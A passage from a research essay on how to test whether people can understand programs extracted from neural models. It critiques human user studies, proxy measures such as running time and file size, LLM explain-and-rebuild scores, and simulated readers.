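Trivedi and colleagues report average improvements of 97.1 per cent with three edits and 125 per cent with five. Most of this comes from FourCorner, where the starting score was so low that a gain of 0.5 is an improvement of 200 per cent. The average gains in score were 0.32 and 0.41 respectively. The three-edit results may also partly reflect practice, since participants had already worked on the same programs with five edits allowed.

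One of the edited programs shows that a person may need to understand little of the code to improve it. The original FourCorner program consisted almost entirely of right turns, followed by an instruction to place a marker. An editor added one "move" instruction and two loops near the end. The robot now walks nine squares, places a marker and turns right, and does this four times. The edited program earned the maximum score, but the editor had added a new solution instead of correcting the original method, and the long series of right turns remained. The solution also depends on the size of the grid, because nine steps would not reach the next corner on a larger one.

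The experiment shows that a few programmers can improve short scripts when they can see the score. It is less clear how much reading the code helped, because they could also try changes until the score rose. The researchers could have separated the two by comparing their participants with an automatic search that tried the same number of edits. No one tried to improve a neural network for the same tasks, so there is no direct evidence that the programs were easier to fix than a network.

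### A test for extracted programs

None of these experiments used code extracted from a Transformer Program or a Discrete Transformer, or a circuit from a logic gate network. They used much shorter rules and scripts, whose conditions usually had familiar meanings, so their results don't transfer easily to extracted code. But their designs could be combined to test whether people understand such code.

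The participants should be programmers who know Python but have never worked on these models. Three groups could study the same hard model. One would see only sample inputs and outputs, another would also see the network's activations, and the third would see the samples and the extracted Python. Because the code and the hard model give the same answers, all three groups could face the same questions, and any difference between them would come from what they had studied. A fourth group could study an ordinary transformer of similar accuracy, but that model would make different mistakes, so this group's questions could not be identical to the others'.

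Frequency ranking would suit the prediction test because the learned programs make many mistakes. Participants would predict the program's output at one marked position without running the code. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the program should be wrong on half of the questions, so that participants cannot do well just by knowing how to rank symbols. To test the effect of program length, researchers could train programs of about 700, 1,300 and 2,000 lines for this one task, since comparing a short histogram program with a long ranking program would confuse the effect of length with the difficulty of the task.

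The main outcome would be the share of correct predictions compared with the group that saw only samples, with time as a second measure. If the share rose from 60 to 70 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of a significant result would require about 350 independent answers per group. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each participant answered 20 questions and the correlation between their answers was 0.1, each group would need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many answers, or about 52 people. Each of the studies by Saha and Trivedi had only three participants.

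In a second part, participants could run the code, use a debugger and try to repair a faulty sorting program. They should not see a score to aim for. The researchers could then run each repaired program on all 19,530 possible inputs and count the remaining errors, which would reveal any repair that fixed one case but broke others. Another group could have the same time to write a sorting program from scratch, and comparing the two groups' results would show whether the learned code was worth repairing.

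## Automated substitutes for human tests

The prediction test alone would need more than 150 programmers, 52 in each of three groups, and researchers would have to repeat it for every new kind of program. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) suggests another reason why such tests are rare: participants must understand both programming and the subject of the program, such as the game it plays. For *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 small models, far more than any group of volunteers could read.

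Without a human test, researchers often rely on a program's form. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) describe their factory-scheduling programs as human-readable. They point out that the programs choose between well-known scheduling rules and have at most four levels of conditions, and that ChatGPT-4.1 could explain one of them. But each condition in that program adds up five weighted quantities, and this evidence doesn't show whether factory staff could predict which rule the program will choose.

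An automated test can replace a human test only if its results match those of human readers. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) argues that researchers who use language models to draw conclusions about people have to demonstrate this match rather than assume it. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately. A readability test should give higher scores to programs that people understand than to programs they don't. Its scores should also fall when researchers withhold the program, since otherwise the test measures something other than reading.

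### Running time and file size

Kohler and colleagues use no simulated readers and measure the program itself. They study policies, which are rules that choose an agent's action from the current state of its surroundings. They started with neural networks that already performed well at tasks such as controlling simulated robots and playing Atari games. They then trained simpler "student" policies to imitate these experts:

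1. The expert acts, and the researchers record each state and the expert's action.
2. They fit a student to these records.
3. The student acts, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the student reaches.
4. They add these states and actions to the records and fit the student again.

The third step is there because a student's mistakes lead it into states that the expert never visits. Students that learned only from the expert's own runs did worse.

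The students were linear formulas, decision trees, small neural networks, and oblique trees, whose questions compare weighted sums of several features. To compare them fairly, Kohler and colleagues "unfolded" each one into plain Python that performs one simple operation after another. A linear policy for driving a car up a hill becomes three scores:

```
y0 =  0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
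y1 = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
y2 = −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054
```

The policy takes the action with the highest score. At position −0.5 and velocity 0, the scores are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it takes the third action.

The researchers then measured how long the code takes to choose one action and how many bytes it occupies. They used running time as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The distinction follows Lipton's observation that a large tree may need only a few questions for any one prediction.

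Kohler and colleagues recruited no participants, but checked their measures against published user studies. Those studies had found that decision trees were easier to understand than models built from equations, and that trees of different sizes were not equally interpretable. The running-time results were consistent with ranking trees above neural networks. By size, however, a neural network could rank above a tree with a similar number of parameters. The researchers count this as a success too, because Lipton had argued that a compact network could be more transparent than a deep tree, though he was not reporting a finding about readers. If either ranking counts as agreement, the comparison is a weak test of the size measure.

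Unfolding made a difference, as policies of the same type got almost the same scores before unfolding despite having very different numbers of parameters. Running time also has some independent support, since Slack and colleagues found that people took longer to work out an answer when a model needed more operations.

The type of policy with the best trade-off between these measures and performance varied by task. A neural network did best on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and a tree did best on the Atari game Pong. Policies for LunarLander could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, while only the simpler policies solved Pong. No student solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 numbers.

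These measures would be less informative about a Transformer Program. Its size in bytes measures close to the same thing as a line count, and neither size nor running time depends on what the variables mean. Replacing "previous token" with a short, arbitrary label would make the code shorter and no slower, but harder to read.

### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

Bashir and colleagues test whether a language model can explain a program in words. One copy of GPT-4, the explainer, receives the program and a description of its programming language. It must write a high-level explanation that avoids programming jargon and doesn't go line by line, though it may include numbers. Another copy checks for jargon and can send the explanation back. A third copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the program from the explanation, without access to the original.

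The score compares what the two programs do. If π is one of n programs and B measures how similarly two programs behave, from 0 to 1, then

LINT score = (1/n) Σ B(π, rebuild(explain(π))).

The reconstructor gets five attempts at each program, and only the best one counts.

The researchers validated the score by making programs harder to read and checking whether the score fell. They first compared ten C programs for familiar tasks, such as computing factorials and playing noughts and crosses, with winning entries for the same tasks from a contest for deliberately unreadable C code. The ordinary versions scored 1.0 and the unreadable ones 0.0.

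They also tested policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. A computer search wrote 20 of them and people wrote ten. The researchers padded each policy with lines that did not change its behaviour. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original, and how often it got the same result against the same opponent.

| Policies | Comparison | No padding | Some padding | More padding |
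|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-written | Same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Computer-written | Same result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Human-written | Same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written | Same result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Most actions in MicroRTS are routine, so the scores should be compared with a baseline. A policy picked at random from the same computer-written set chose the same action as the original 73 per cent of the time and got the same result 62 per cent of the time. With the most padding, the rebuilt computer-written policies were no closer to the originals than a randomly picked one.

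This is good evidence that the score responds to clutter, but the researchers did not test their assumption that people would find the padded programs harder to understand. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the policy, or less about an unusual programming language than its users. They still regard user studies as the gold standard.

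Comparing behaviour can also hide a misunderstanding. In one example, the original policy gives top priority to training workers, while the rebuilt one puts that instruction in a different loop, where it has lower priority. The two still behave identically because the player can't afford or carry out the competing actions at the start of a game. Someone who had read only the explanation would not have learned that training workers had top priority.

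The problem would be worse for a learned program that almost solves a familiar task. One of Lee and colleagues' sorting models fails on 13 of 19,530 possible inputs. A reconstructor given the explanation "it sorts the symbols" could write an ordinary sorting program that agrees with the learned one on 99.93 per cent of inputs. The score would be nearly perfect even though the explanation contained nothing about the learned method or its mistakes.

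Bashir and colleagues also warn against training a system to maximise the score, because the explainer could then learn to pass on the code in a form no person would find helpful.

### Simulators that succeed without the explanation

Researchers can also give a language model the prediction test they give to people. *ConSim* (2025) did this for explanations of text classifiers. It describes simulated users as an approximation that can justify later human studies, and cites earlier evidence that their results tend to correlate with those of real users.

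*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended that work on six datasets, with four language models as simulators. Each simulator had to predict which label a classifier would give to a text. In every condition, it first saw the task description and the names of the labels. Some conditions added 20 examples with the classifier's predictions, explanations of the classifier, or both. The explanations were lists of concepts the classifier used, scores for each word's importance, or reasons written in ordinary language. As in Hase and Bansal's experiments with people, the classifier was wrong on half of the selected texts.

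Given only the task description and label names, with no information about the classifier, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even a simulator that matches all of the classifier's correct predictions must also match 40 per cent of its mistakes to reach 0.7. Perhaps the same texts caused errors in both models. Three of the four simulators averaged between about 0.64 and 0.68 in every condition, and even the most helpful explanations generally added only one to three points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, usually scored lower with explanations.

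Small gains could simply mean that the explanations were poor, since most of those that Hase and Bansal gave to people did not clearly help either. But other results suggest that the simulators were mainly solving the classification task themselves:

- On film reviews, their predictions matched the correct label more than 90 per cent of the time when they saw no examples, but matched the classifier only about half the time.
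- Across all datasets, predictions made under different conditions agreed 77 to 90 per cent of the time.
- For texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which it marked as evidence against the label. The two methods had the same average score, 0.712.
- Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered its score.

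Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could rely less on prior knowledge.

*ConSim* tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the label names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on. Poché and colleagues show that this replacement creates another shortcut. They added a fake explanation that only reveals the hidden names, for example by associating Class_0 with "surgeon". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored 0.022 higher than the best real concept method and 0.138 higher than the condition without explanations.

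The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step before answering, so more capable models might use explanations better. Poché and colleagues recommend testing several simulators, using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, including more examples that the classifier gets wrong, and adding a fake explanation that reveals only the labels.

Similar controls would suit extracted programs. One simulator should receive the program, and another only the name of the task and some sample outputs. Most of the questions should concern inputs on which the program gets the task wrong. A third simulator could receive a different program for the same task. If it did as well as the first, the test would not be measuring understanding of the right program.

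### Code that people understand and code that models understand

Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, compared language models directly with human readers of code. They used data that Scalabrino and colleagues had collected from 63 students and professional developers, who made 444 assessments of pieces of Java code. In each assessment, the participant said whether they understood the code and then answered questions about it. Participants claimed to understand the code in 69.5 per cent of assessments, but answered at least half the questions correctly in only 50.2 per cent.

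Rong and colleagues measured a model's understanding of code in four ways. In the first, the model answered the same multiple-choice questions as the participants. In the other three, it wrote many summaries of the code, and the researchers checked whether the summaries were consistent with each other, similar to a stronger model's summary, or correct according to a stronger model. They then tested whether the models understood the same code as the people.

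The best models had F1 scores of about 72 per cent, which the researchers describe as partial or moderate alignment. However, a test that labelled every piece of code "understandable" would do equally well. By the summary-similarity measure, GPT-4o and four other models did exactly that. They found all the code that people understood (a recall of 100 per cent), but only 57 per cent of the code they labelled understandable really was, which gives

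F1 = 2 × 0.57 × 1 / (0.57 + 1) = 0.726.

A better measure here is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen piece of code that people understood scores higher than one they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and most of the results were close to that, so the models' scores were almost useless for predicting which code people would find difficult.

The researchers report that models agree most with professional developers. On the summary-similarity measure, seven of the nine models had the same F1 scores of 86.4 per cent for professionals and 59.2 per cent for undergraduates. A test that labelled all code understandable would get these scores if professionals understood about 76 per cent of the code and undergraduates about 42 per cent. Much of the apparent agreement with professionals may therefore only reflect that they understood more of the code. The AUC provides some better evidence, as it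 reached 0.74 for professionals with one model and measure and stayed near 0.5 for students. But 0.74 was the highest value across many possible thresholds, so it probably overstates how well the method would work on new code.

Telling a model to act as a bachelor's student or a senior engineer did not reliably bring its results closer to that group's. Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 simpler measures and found that none correlated significantly with how well people understood the code. The code consisted of ordinary Java methods, so a measure might still distinguish a ten-line program from one with 2,000 lines.

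### When the reader can run the code

Extracted programs pose a problem that most explanations don't, because a language model can execute them, either by tracing the code line by line or by running it in a Python interpreter if it has one. It will then predict every output correctly whether or not the program makes sense.

Using a model with an interpreter in place of a person to test simulatability could be misleading. The model would get a perfect score on a three-line program, but also on Lee and colleagues' programs for frequency ranking, whose ranking algorithms nobody has recovered. A person could also follow the frequency-ranking code mechanically, but not in a reasonable time, which Lipton's definition of simulatability requires.

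Automated tests have a similar problem, because their scores depend on how well a particular language model calculates. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 tests in which GPT-4o reads a printed description of a fitted model and answers questions about it. In one test, GPT-4o failed to find an input that would produce a given output from a short linear formula, although the formula contained all the necessary information. A language model that calculates better would pass, and the same formula would seem more interpretable.

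Singh and colleagues avoid this objection by claiming only to measure how interpretable a model is to AI agents. They had coding agents redesign models to improve both this interpretability score and predictive accuracy, and held out 157 of the 200 tests to check for memorised answers. The resulting models helped agents analyse data, as intended. The score would be a poor target for designing programs for people, because an agent may easily use a format that people find unreadable.

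Separating reading from prediction could make execution less useful. A language model could read the program and write an explanation of at most 200 words, and a second model could predict outputs from the explanation alone. A program with thousands of arbitrary branches would not fit into 200 words, so the explainer would have to find a pattern. As before, the questions should focus on inputs where the program gets the task wrong, and the explanation should have to lead to better predictions than one that only names the task. People could take the same test with the same explanations. Their scores would show whether the explanation was useful, but not whether they could have understood the code without the model's help.

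To find out whether any such score can replace human readers, researchers would need to test people and models on the same extracted programs and compare the rankings. Three programs would be too few, because a random ranking would have a one in six chance of matching the human ranking exactly. With six programs, that chance would be one in 720.
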